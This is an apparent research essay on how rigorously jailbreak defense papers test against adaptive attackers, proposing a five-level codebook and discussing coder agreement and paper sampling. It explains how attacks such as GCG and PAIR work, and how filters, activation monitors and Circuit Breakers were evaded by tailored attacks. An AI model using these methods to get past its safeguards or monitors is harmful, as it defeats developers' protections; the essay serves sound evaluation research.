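# How often Chinese and Western jailbreak defense papers test against attackers who know the defense

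## Fixed jailbreak tests and attackers who know the defense

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak defense is anything developers add to prevent this, which could be an extra prompt, a filter, further training, or a change to the model's internal processing. Researchers who publish a defense usually report how many jailbreaks still get through, and that number depends heavily on the attacker. Some papers use a fixed test set of attack prompts collected beforehand and not changed in response to the defense. Others use an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows how the defense works keeps changing the attack to get past it.

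No known published count establishes how often published defenses face an adaptive attack, or whether papers led from China differ in this from papers led from North America, Europe or Australia. The closest evidence is a general claim in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which re-attacked 12 defenses and states that most defenses for language models are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks. The paper gives no tally, by country or otherwise. Its claim also covers prompt injection, a different threat in which a third party plants instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

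### Defenses and the attack success rate

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts defenses by the point at which they act. Prompt defenses add safety instructions before the user's message. Filters screen the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Training defenses build refusal into the model by changing its weights, which adds little overhead at the time of use. The remaining defenses act while the model is writing, for instance by steering its choice of the next word or by monitoring its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) for signs of a jailbreak.

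The usual measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) attacked the open model Vicuna-13B with 100 harmful requests and succeeded on 88, a rate of 88%. They then sent the attack prompts to the same model protected by SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several randomly garbled copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the answers. This time 39 succeeded. The defense had lowered the rate by 49 percentage points, which is 49/88 = 56% of the original successes, and a paper may correctly report either figure. With only 100 requests, the 39% has a margin of error of nine or ten points on each side from chance alone.

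Most papers use a program, called a judge, to decide which answers count as harmful, and different judges give different results. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts, the filter model Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless answers. GPT-4 missed 7% and wrongly flagged 16%. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a cruder method, counting an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule counts gibberish as a success and a fully harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" as a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons use success rates that aren't comparable, for reasons like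 these. The difference between a 5% rate in one paper and a 20% rate in another may come entirely from how each paper measured success.

### GCG and PAIR

Two automatic searches for jailbreaks need explaining early, because defense papers so often borrow them.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to add after it. The search minimizes the loss L(x) = −log p(y | request, x), where x is the suffix, y is a short phrase of agreement that opens the reply, and p is the probability that the model gives to that phrase. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun by agreeing. At each of 500 steps, GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss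 would change if a token changed, to shortlist replacements. It then tries 512 candidates and keeps the best. These 256,000 evaluations per request took Chao and colleagues 1.8 hours on a data-center graphics processor. GCG also needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker must have the model's weights. Zou and colleagues got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests from Vicuna-7B and to 56 of 100 from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes that they found on open models also worked on closed ones, though unevenly. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

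PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attack by Chao and colleagues that produced the 88% above, needs only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send text and read the replies. A second language model writes a candidate prompt in ordinary prose, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the whole exchange to write another prompt. PAIR searches for any prompt that the judge marks as a success, without using gradients or minimizing a loss. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so each request took at most 90 queries. Against Vicuna, a success took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average. With the same settings, the success rate was 48% against the early 2024 version of GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and 0% against Claude 2.

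Both searches adapt to the model they attack, but as released, neither targets a particular defense. Chao and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG's suffixes look like random characters, and the filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%. PAIR writes readable English, and its success only fell from 88% to 81%. The same filter therefore looks nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on which attack the tester chose. In both cases, the search ran against the undefended model, and the filter was applied only afterwards. An attacker who knew about the filter could add a penalty for improbable wording to GCG's loss, and the 3% figure doesn't measure how well that would work.

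### Why the attacker gets to know the design

People assumed that attackers had full knowledge of a defense long before computers existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing on military ciphers, argued that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it, and that only a key, which its users can change, should need to be secret. This is practical because designs leak, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key.

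Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allowed a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. For academic jailbreak defenses, it is realistic to assume that attackers know the design, because the paper describes it.

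A fixed test measures whether one particular prompt gets through for each harmful request. A real attacker can choose any prompt, including that one, so the success rate on a fixed set is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. A high rate is enough to show that the defense is bad, but a low rate is compatible with almost any success rate for the best attacker. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

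Fixed tests are useful because they need few resources, are repeatable, and give every defense the same inputs. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, describes attacks that the developers held back from training as a test of generalization across a declared distribution (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). This is the right test for someone who wants to know whether a filter built on one half of a jailbreak collection catches the other half. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. That seems too strong for jailbreaks, since plenty of users presumably paste in a prompt they found online. But it is right about any paper that claims its defense is robust, because that claim also covers attackers who do more than paste in a prompt.

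### The record with image classifiers

Computer vision researchers faced a similar problem with adversarial examples before chatbots became common. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers published many defenses from the mid-2010s on, and most were later broken.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial images. One method gave the classifier an extra category for adversarial images and trained it to use that category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm against the network with the detector built in, the attack succeeded every time, though it had to alter the images about 10% more.

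A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients that attacks follow, for example by passing the image through a step with no usable derivative. Adversarial images still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them. By substituting a smooth approximation for the broken step, or averaging over a defense's randomness, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also noted that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

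*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of writing. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the recent defenses they selected from leading conferences, even though almost all had been published with adaptive tests. Those tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning by hand to each defense.

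Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so their thirteen-out-of-thirteen result doesn't estimate how many defenses fail in general. But it does show the limits of counting adaptive tests. A field can go from almost no papers running these tests to almost all of them doing so in three years, and still publish defenses that the next competent attacker can break. The count only measures whether papers attempted an adaptive test, which is a weak standard. The few approaches to image classification that have held up since then have drawbacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Training on adversarial images scales poorly to large models, and methods with a mathematical guarantee tend to cover only very small alterations.

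Language model researchers have now at least stated the norm of testing defenses against attackers who know them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines a defense that reads a model's internal states, calls such adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims".

### What an attacker gains by watching the replies

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives some idea of the size of the effect. It tests the security of agents (models that process outside material to carry out tasks) rather than jailbreaks proper, and 11 of its 21 scenarios are prompt injections. An attack might succeed, for example, if a model that assesses vendors passes one that should fail, or if a coding assistant reveals a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker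 and defender over 945 battles. The attacker saw each reply before writing its next message, while the defender began every round with no memory of the last.

Attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of battles in the first round, depending on the defending model, so a test that stopped after one message would have made all three models look nearly flawless. Within 15 rounds, attackers succeeded in 8.3 to 19.0% of battles, as Jain and colleagues report in the conference abstract. Their full text of July 2026 gives slightly lower figures, 7.9 to 16.8%, and the success rate was still rising in the final round.

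Some of that rise could come from having fifteen tries instead of one, rather than from learning. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios by giving all attackers 15 attempts but letting only some see their earlier messages and the replies. Those who could see them won 13 of 36 battles, and those who could not won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, and three scenarios are a small sample. Still, extra tries can't easily explain 11 wins against none. The defender's lack of memory also helped the attackers. In a separate comparison, they won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that did not remember the conversation and 17 of 54 against one that did.

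These attackers learned from replies. An attacker who had also read a paper describing the defense would presumably start with an advantage, but the benchmark doesn't measure how large.

Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles testing on a fixed set of prompts. They took the winning message sequences from 62 battles and replayed them unchanged. The replays worked in 67% of trials against the model that each sequence had originally beaten, but in 12% against the other two models. A defense tested only on prompts collected against another system may therefore show a low attack success rate without having stopped any attack aimed at it.

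## Deciding whether a paper's test counts as adaptive

Many tests fall between a fixed list of prompts and an attacker who has read the paper, so counting adaptive tests requires a codebook (written rules for assigning each paper to a category). Athalye and colleagues gave a usable definition in their work on image classifiers. An attack is adaptive if someone constructs it after the defenders have fixed their design and uses knowledge of that design, restricted only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do). This definition settles the easy cases, but it is less clear how to classify a paper that runs GCG or PAIR exactly as released against the defended model.

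### Five levels

A codebook with five levels can keep these cases apart. The examples in the table all concern a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text.

| Level | What the testers did | Example with a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0, fixed | Sent attack prompts that someone had collected in advance | Pass a public collection of jailbreaks through the filter |
| 1, transferred | Ran a generic search against the undefended model, then sent the results to the defended one | Find GCG suffixes on the bare model, then see how many the filter catches |
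| 2, in the loop | Ran a generic search, unmodified, with the defense in place | Run PAIR against the filtered model, so that the attacking model sees each refusal |
| 3, tailored | Changed the attack's objective or method for this defense | Add a penalty for improbable wording to GCG's loss |
| 4, intensive | Met level 3 with several kinds of attack, a stated large budget, or human or outside testers | Run the modified GCG and also recruit people who have read the paper to try by hand |

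A paper receives the level of its most demanding test, whether or not the attack succeeded, because the level describes what the authors tried.

Whether a test is level 1 or level 2 depends on what guides the attack's search. PAIR adapts to a filter as soon as it is in place, because the attacking model uses the refusals to rewrite its prompts. GCG's loss depends only on the target model's own probabilities, so a filter in front of the model doesn't change the search, and the test stays at level 1. Level 2 is hard to avoid when a defense retrains the model, because running GCG on the retrained weights already includes the defense in the search. Reaching level 2 therefore takes less effort for training defenses than for filters, which matters if the groups in a comparison favor different kinds of defense.

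Level 3 requires a change that makes sense only because of how the defense works. More search steps or a new random seed do not qualify. A 2021 survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, similarly says that adaptive attacks mostly use the same tools as ordinary ones but aim to get around a specific defense. In a clear example from *Revisiting JBShield*, attackers faced defenses that look for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activations, so they searched for prompts that produce both a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations. The same paper also shows how large the gap between levels 2 and 3 can be, using Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to interrupt its own processing of harmful content. Other researchers modified an attack from the original evaluation in three ways and succeeded every time on both released models.

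For level 4, the codebook needs to define "several kinds" and "large". Nasr and colleagues sort attacks into four families: searches guided by gradients, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model learns from its scores), searches that mutate and select prompts, and human testers. Attacks from two or more families, each adapted to the defense, can count as several kinds. A workable cut-off for a large budget is ten times the released attack's default, which for PAIR means 900 queries per request instead of 90. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so coders should also record the stated budget so that others can apply a different cut-off.

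Two more columns should record the attacker's access and whether the paper calls its own test adaptive. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the weights, those who see output probabilities, and those who see only text. An attacker who sees only text may still know the defense's design in detail, so limited access does not imply a low level. The adaptive label is a poor guide to a test's strength, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses despite their adaptive tests, but comparing the label with the level shows how authors use the word.

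### Three thresholds

Counting adaptive tests also requires a threshold for which levels qualify. Levels 2 and up qualify under the loose threshold, levels 3 and up under the middle threshold, and only level 4 under the strict threshold.

The argument for the loose threshold is that a search guided by the defended system's responses adjusts to the defense, even without a description of it. PAIR's attacking model may switch to plain wording after odd wording gets refused, without any information about perplexity. Jain and colleagues compared attackers who could see the replies with attackers who could not, and their results suggest that such feedback can matter a great deal. Nasr and colleagues also broke most of the 12 defenses they tested with general search methods, which they tuned and scaled up rather than invented.

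Nasr and colleagues nonetheless reject the loose threshold. They describe current practice as either reusing static prompts or running generic attacks such as GCG on relatively low budgets, and they call both approaches neither adaptive nor sufficient. They object both that the attacks aren't changed to suit the defense and that the budgets are too low. A generic search with an enormous budget would meet only the second objection, so it stays at level 2. Generic searches can also fail because a defense disrupts the signal they follow while leaving the jailbreaks in place, as many image defenses did with gradients. Such a failure is very little evidence that the defense works.

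The middle threshold best fits the definition by Athalye and colleagues and seems the right default for comparing testing practice. Under it, a test counts as adaptive if the authors considered how their own design might fail and built an attack based on that. Its weakness is that one small change is enough, so an author who adds a half-hearted penalty to GCG's loss gets the same code as one who spends a month looking for the weakest point.

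The effort put into an attack starts to matter at the strict threshold. Nasr and colleagues follow the security research convention of giving the attacker plenty of computing power. They argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defense in 24 hours, the defense shouldn't count as secure just because the attack is expensive. They also think a comprehensive evaluation should include human attackers, because skilled people still find jailbreaks that automatic searches miss. Their own human test was an online competition with over 500 participants. Most university groups presumably can't recruit that many people, so a gap between two groups of papers at the strict threshold could reflect funding as much as attitudes to testing.

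A count should include results for all three thresholds, because a stricter threshold can only lower each group's share of adaptive tests but can widen or reverse the gap between groups.

### Hard cases

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter made of language-model agents. The filter compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and, if it finds no close match, with summaries of 30 papers on attack strategies. Another agent checks the answers. The main evaluation includes GCG and PAIR prompts that had been optimized on the target models without the filter, which is level 1. The paper's "Adaptive Adversary Analysis" section adds two more tests, which deserve different codes.

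In one, Chang and colleagues added five canonical prompt-injection suffixes to jailbreak prompts to try to make the input filter answer "uncertain". The filter still detected between 85.9% and 93.1% of the prompts, depending on the suffix. Level 0 fits this test better than level 3, because the suffixes follow patterns from an earlier paper, the team didn't revise them when they failed, and they would look the same for any other filter that runs on a language model. A coder could still argue for level 3, since the suffixes aim for an "uncertain" verdict, which is specific to this defense.

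The other test used GPT-4o-mini to replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the filter's own similarity score fell below its threshold for a match. Only this defense produces that score, so the test, and therefore the paper, reaches level 3. It is a weak level 3, though, because the reworded prompts did worse than the originals. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 escaped the comparison with known jailbreaks, 48 got past the whole input filter, and 20 (1.4%) obtained a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% for the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording a jailbreak to look unfamiliar may also remove what made it work. That may be true, but the attack also targeted only one of the filter's two input checks. A sensible attacker would have kept the originals that worked, so this attacker's real success rate is at least 4.9%. To avoid this problem, Athalye and colleagues recommend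 counting the most successful attack for each input and averaging over inputs, instead of averaging each attack separately and reporting the best one.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs to keep customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. The main text assumes a malicious user who can query the agent but cannot see inside it, and the main evaluation uses a fixed benchmark of messages. A single paragraph in an appendix reports a much more demanding test, in which six language models attacked the filter over several turns with one of three tiers of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the verbatim lists of requests that the filter allows. Knowing the lists helped attackers most, while knowing the exact model added nothing. In the worst case, the filter blocked over 85% of attacks.

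This is a level 3 test, because the attackers had the defense's specification when they wrote their prompts. It isn't level 4, because six models following the same procedure are one kind of attack, and the appendix doesn't state how many turns they had or how many attacks they made. Pal and colleagues never call the test adaptive. The 85% block rate is also hard to interpret, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks, and the paper doesn't explain how refusals were scored. If half of all attempts were refusals and counted as blocked, an 85% block rate would mean that 30% of the real attacks got through.

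*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "adaptive" to describe its defense. The filter, built on the small model GPT-2, flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then retrains on them. Yang and colleagues took 1,050 harmful requests and rewrote each with one of ten known templates or encodings, such as a simple cipher or a translation into Zulu. They trained the filter on examples of each attack and tested it on 50 held-out examples of the same attack. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate. They never changed the attacks in response to the filter, so the paper is at level 0. An attacker who tailored jailbreaks to this filter would look for ones so similar to ordinary requests that the filter would neither flag them as unfamiliar nor retrain on them.

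Coders can use keyword searches to find passages worth reading, but not to assign levels. A search for "adaptive" would return AdaptiveGuard, which has no adaptive test. In Persona Guardrail, the same search would find only sentences about defenses and miss the test that counts as adaptive.

Certified defenses need their own rule. They come with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits, adaptive or not, can succeed, but the proof doesn't cover attacks outside those limits. The 2021 computer vision survey warns that people sometimes assume certified defenses resist adaptive attacks in general. It cites the "Shadow Attack", which broke several certified defenses by changing images more than the proofs allowed for while keeping the changes hard to notice. With jailbreaks, the limits can be very narrow. For example, a proof about suffixes of up to 20 tokens doesn't cover PAIR,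 which rewrites the entire prompt. Coders should therefore record the certificate and its limits in a separate column, and base the level on the attacks the authors ran.

Finally, coders have to read the appendices. A coder who stopped at the conclusion of Persona Guardrail would put it at level 0, below every threshold, when it belongs at level 3 and passes two of them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the adaptive test of Progent, a defense that restricts what an agent can do with its tools, is also in an appendix, Appendix E of the Progent paper. Appendices can differ between conference and preprint versions, so the record should state which version the coder read.

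### Getting coders to agree

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) offer a good model for this kind of work in *Chasing Shadows*. They checked 72 papers on language models and security, from eight leading conferences, for nine methodological pitfalls, such as failing to identify the exact model. Fifteen researchers shared the reading, after trying out their guidelines on a few papers and revising them. Two reviewers rated each paper independently, discussed their differences, and took unresolved ones to a larger group. The team kept both the initial and final ratings.

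Their labels for a pitfall were present, partly present, likely present, not present, not applicable and unclear from the text. A separate entry recorded whether the authors had discussed it. The "unclear" label would be useful here too, for instance when a paper reports a GCG result without saying whether the search ran on the defended model. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, also labels gaps in the evidence. It found 660 links between an attack and a safeguard in the literature, of which only 278 had a direct test, and marked the rest "not evaluated" instead of guessing how well the safeguard would work.

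The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

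Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 papers reaches level 3. Both say yes to 8 papers and both say no to 24. Only coder A says yes to another 6, and only coder B says yes to the remaining 2. They agree on 32 of 40, so p_o = 0.80. Coder A says yes to 14 papers (35%) and coder B to 10 (25%). By chance they would both say yes 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% of the time and both say no 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75% of the time, so p_e = 0.575. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53, which by a common convention counts as only "moderate" agreement, even though the coders agree on 80% of the papers.

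Kappa drops further when one answer is rare, as "yes" may well be at the strict threshold. If both coders say "yes" to 1 paper and "no" to 35, and each says "yes" to 2 that the other rejects, they agree on 90% of the 40 papers, yet kappa is only 0.28. Nearly all their agreement is on papers that obviously fail, and they agree on only 1 of the 5 papers that either coder passed. A count should include both raw agreement and kappa for each threshold.

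Published agreement figures vary widely even within one study. Evertz and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that lets different people rate different papers, and it ranged from 0.27 to 0.77 across the nine pitfalls. They give the mean as 0.55, though the nine values in their table average 0.50. Reviewers took only 25 of the 648 ratings to the larger group, but that count excludes disagreements that two reviewers settled between themselves. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, reports 0.71 for its main coding decision. Its coders also compared each new case with earlier ones in the same category to keep the category's meaning consistent.

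In *Chasing Shadows*, reviewers agreed fairly well on whether a paper left out model details (0.69), for which the guidelines listed what to look for. They agreed poorly on whether a paper's claims went beyond the models it had tested (0.27) and whether test data had leaked into training (0.28), which they often had to infer. This suggests that coders using the adaptive codebook will disagree more when they have to infer an answer. They can usually look up whether a search ran on the defended system, but deciding whether someone changed an attack "for this defense" takes more judgment. Most disagreements will probably fall between levels 2 and 3, where the middle threshold lies.

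*Reflective Computing* (2026) handles disagreement between coders in a way worth copying. Its two coders had four systematic disagreements, all traceable to decisions the codebook had left open. The second coder then recoded material after seeing both sets of scores, but the paper takes its reliability figures only from the first, independent round. It uses Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data, which treats a large disagreement on an ordered scale as worse than a small one. That suits a five-level scale, but a disagreement between levels 2 and 3, though only one step, changes whether a defense paper's test counts as adaptive at the middle threshold.

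Someone other than the coder should remove names, affiliations and acknowledgments from the papers before coding starts. A coder who expects Chinese or Western papers to test less thoroughly may decide doubtful cases to fit that expectation, and even a few such decisions could create a gap between small groups. The choice of models or a reference to "our previous work" can still reveal who wrote a paper, but removing the other details takes little work.

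Language models could do much of the reading, but the evidence on how accurately they classify text comes mostly from a different task, grading other models' answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator labeled 618 responses without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. Measured against the human labels, the grader found 69% of the successful attacks, and 85% of the attacks it labeled successful were. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so these figures are a poor guide to typical ones. On the 341 responses where the grader's five judgments were split, it agreed with the annotator 56% of the time, for a kappa of 0.01, which is close to chance. Even when its judgments were unanimous, the two agreed on only 63 of 80 responses. The annotator later relabeled 124 responses and gave the same answer 93% of the time, so human inconsistency explains only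 part of the disagreement. Agreement between repeated runs of a language model is therefore no substitute for checking its labels against people's.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers who use such labels have several people check a statistically meaningful sample and report how closely they agree. For adaptive testing, people would code a sample of papers by hand, including many near the border between levels 2 and 3. Until someone has done this, it is safer to use language models only to extract every passage that describes an attack, including those in appendices, and have two people decide the level.

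## Choosing the papers and deciding which are Chinese or Western

A codebook lets two readers assign a level to any defense paper, but the share of adaptive tests they find still depends on which papers they read and which of those they call Chinese. Statisticians call the list or search that supplies the papers a sampling frame. Every frame is biased, but this does little harm to a comparison between countries unless the bias differs much between the two groups, as it would if the frame picked up polished conference papers from one country and unfinished drafts from the other.

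### Four existing reviews

The easiest way to choose papers is to use an existing list, and four recent reviews contain one. Xu and colleagues, eleven of whom work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one at Microsoft, compare 20 defenses. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, list 45 guardrails, which they define as outside mechanisms that monitor and control a model without changing its weights, in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review.) Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Connecticut, have the largest collection, 272 papers, in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026), at two Brazilian universities, cover 88 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against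 Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*.

| Review | What it covers | Where the papers came from | What it records about defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 272 papers on attacks, defenses, benchmarks and datasets, up to May 2026 | Earlier surveys and security bibliographies, with or without public code | Whether the defense detects or mitigates, where it acts, and how |
| Correia and colleagues | 88 studies, up to August 2025 | A keyword search, the references of a US government report, and 17 additions | Short description, need for access to the model, public code, results by model and attack set |
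| Wang and colleagues | 45 guardrails | A compilation of existing work on guardrails | Venue, stage, technique, unit of text checked, whether it alters inputs, access needed, explainability |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 defenses | Examples from five stages of defense | Public code, access needed, transfer to other models, extra models, fine-tuning, cost |

None of these reviews has a column for adaptive testing or for the country where the authors work, so they can't supply the missing count by country.

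Some of their labels could mislead a reader looking for adaptive tests. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails into static and dynamic, and at one point explain "dynamic" as "adaptive". They use the term for guardrails that alter the user's input, as SmoothLLM does when it garbles copies of a prompt. The label describes the defense, not the attacks used to test it. Correia and colleagues call GCG an adaptive attack, apparently because it uses the target model's gradients. Under the codebook, a paper that runs GCG as released reaches level 2 at most.

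Correia and colleagues also count how often each attack appears in the 88 studies. GCG appears in 25; AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks through mutation and crossover, appears in 11; and PAIR appears in 10. The GCG count includes uses of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with the attack. A paper can use the requests without running any search, so the 25 studies could be at any level from 0 up.

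Hong and colleagues come closest with an attack category called "Defensive Mechanism Bypass", which covers attacks on known blind spots, such as languages that safety training handles poorly. But the category classifies attack papers and doesn't show which attacks the defense papers tried. Hong and colleagues also ran their own benchmark of nine defenses, testing every attack on the model with its defense in place. That is level 2 for a search guided by the model's replies, such as PAIR. They deliberately chose attacks that work across many models, and none of the 20 was built for a particular defense. Their results are therefore evidence about the nine defenses, but not about how the papers that proposed those defenses tested them.

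The lists also overlap little. Only about eight of Xu and colleagues' 20 defenses appear among Wang and colleagues' 45 guardrails. The guardrail list leaves out Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to behave responsibly to the user's message, and SafeDecoding, which uses a safety-trained model to shift the choice of each next word, though both are among the 20. Gradient Cuff, which detects jailbreaks from how a model's tendency to refuse changes with small variations in the prompt, is on the guardrail list but not among the 20. If two people used the same codebook but each coded a different list, they would be describing largely different papers.

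Xu and colleagues infer that defense research lags far behind attack research because their tables contain 34 attacks and 20 defenses. They may well be right, but those counts depend on which examples they chose, so they aren't enough to show it. Wang and colleagues found more than twice as many defenses while looking only at guardrails.

A coder also can't use the number of methods in a review as the denominator for a rate. Correia and colleagues include methods for watermarking a model's output, which have no jailbreak success rate to report, and the attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which they list as tools for evaluating a system. Counting these among the papers without an adaptive test would wrongly lower the rate. A smaller problem is that two of the 45 guardrails come from a single preprint. If one adaptive test in that preprint covered both, a count of guardrails would include the test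 twice.

### Where else the papers could come from

Anyone can reproduce a list made by reading every defense paper at a fixed set of conferences, which is how Evertz and colleagues assembled their 72 papers. But papers at these conferences have passed peer review, and some will include an adaptive test only because a reviewer asked for one. Adaptive tests are therefore probably more common at good conferences than in the field as a whole.

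The share of papers that test against attackers who know the defense presumably depends on the conference. Security researchers have long assumed a knowledgeable attacker, so reviewers at security conferences may be quicker to object to tests that use only fixed attacks than reviewers at language processing conferences. If either the Chinese or the Western group sends more of its papers to security conferences, that group can appear to test more thoroughly even if both groups test at the same rate within each conference.

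Choosing papers by venue would also leave out many defenses. In Wang and colleagues' table, only 17 of the 45 guardrails are listed with a conference or journal. The other 28 are listed as preprints, except for one model release. They include SmoothLLM, Meta's filter Llama Guard, and Anthropic's pair of filters, Constitutional Classifiers. Some preprints reach a conference later, but companies often have little need to publish at one. If Western companies test their defenses harder than universities do, a list restricted to conferences would understate the Western rate.

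A keyword search of the preprint server arXiv comes closest to complete coverage, because most researchers in the field post their papers there. It also brings in early drafts, course projects and rejected papers, which probably lowers the rate of adaptive testing. The size of this effect could differ between Chinese and Western papers if, for example, one group of researchers tends to post before submission and the other after acceptance. A coder could check this by recording whether each paper had passed review when it was posted.

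The choice of search terms also affects the count. Correia and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed publications, for papers about language models whose title, abstract or keywords contain "prompt injection" or a word beginning with "jailbreak". This search would miss a paper on safety training that uses only terms like "alignment" or "harmful requests". Training defenses reach level 2 more easily than filters do, so missing them would tend to lower the rate at the loose threshold. The search should not include the word "adaptive", because that would select papers partly by the result that the count is meant to measure.

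Most of the work is screening. Correia and colleagues found 250 candidates through their search and the references of a report on attacks against AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They discarded 154 for not proposing, building and testing a defense, and 71 met all the criteria. They later added 17 that covered important strategies missing from the first 71. That is reasonable for a catalog of defenses, but someone estimating a rate should keep such additions separate because they were chosen by hand.

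Taking papers from earlier surveys, as Hong and colleagues partly did, saves searching but carries over the surveys' choices. Well-known papers are the most likely to be included. Some are well known because they were careful and others because someone broke their defenses, so it is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the rate. Reviewers also know their own work best. Wang and colleagues' table includes SelfDefend, a filter from largely the same team. There is nothing improper in that, but reviewers in Shanghai and Connecticut will probably have heard of different papers. Merging lists from several countries should reduce the problem.

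The share of defenses with public code gives some idea of how selective such lists can be. In Xu and colleagues' table, 16 of the 20 defenses (80%) have public code. In the broader review by Correia and colleagues, 54 of the 88 studies (61%) do, even counting partial releases. The lists differ in other ways, so the gap may have several causes. It could still matter, because code makes a defense easier for outsiders to attack, and researchers who expect this may test more carefully before releasing it.

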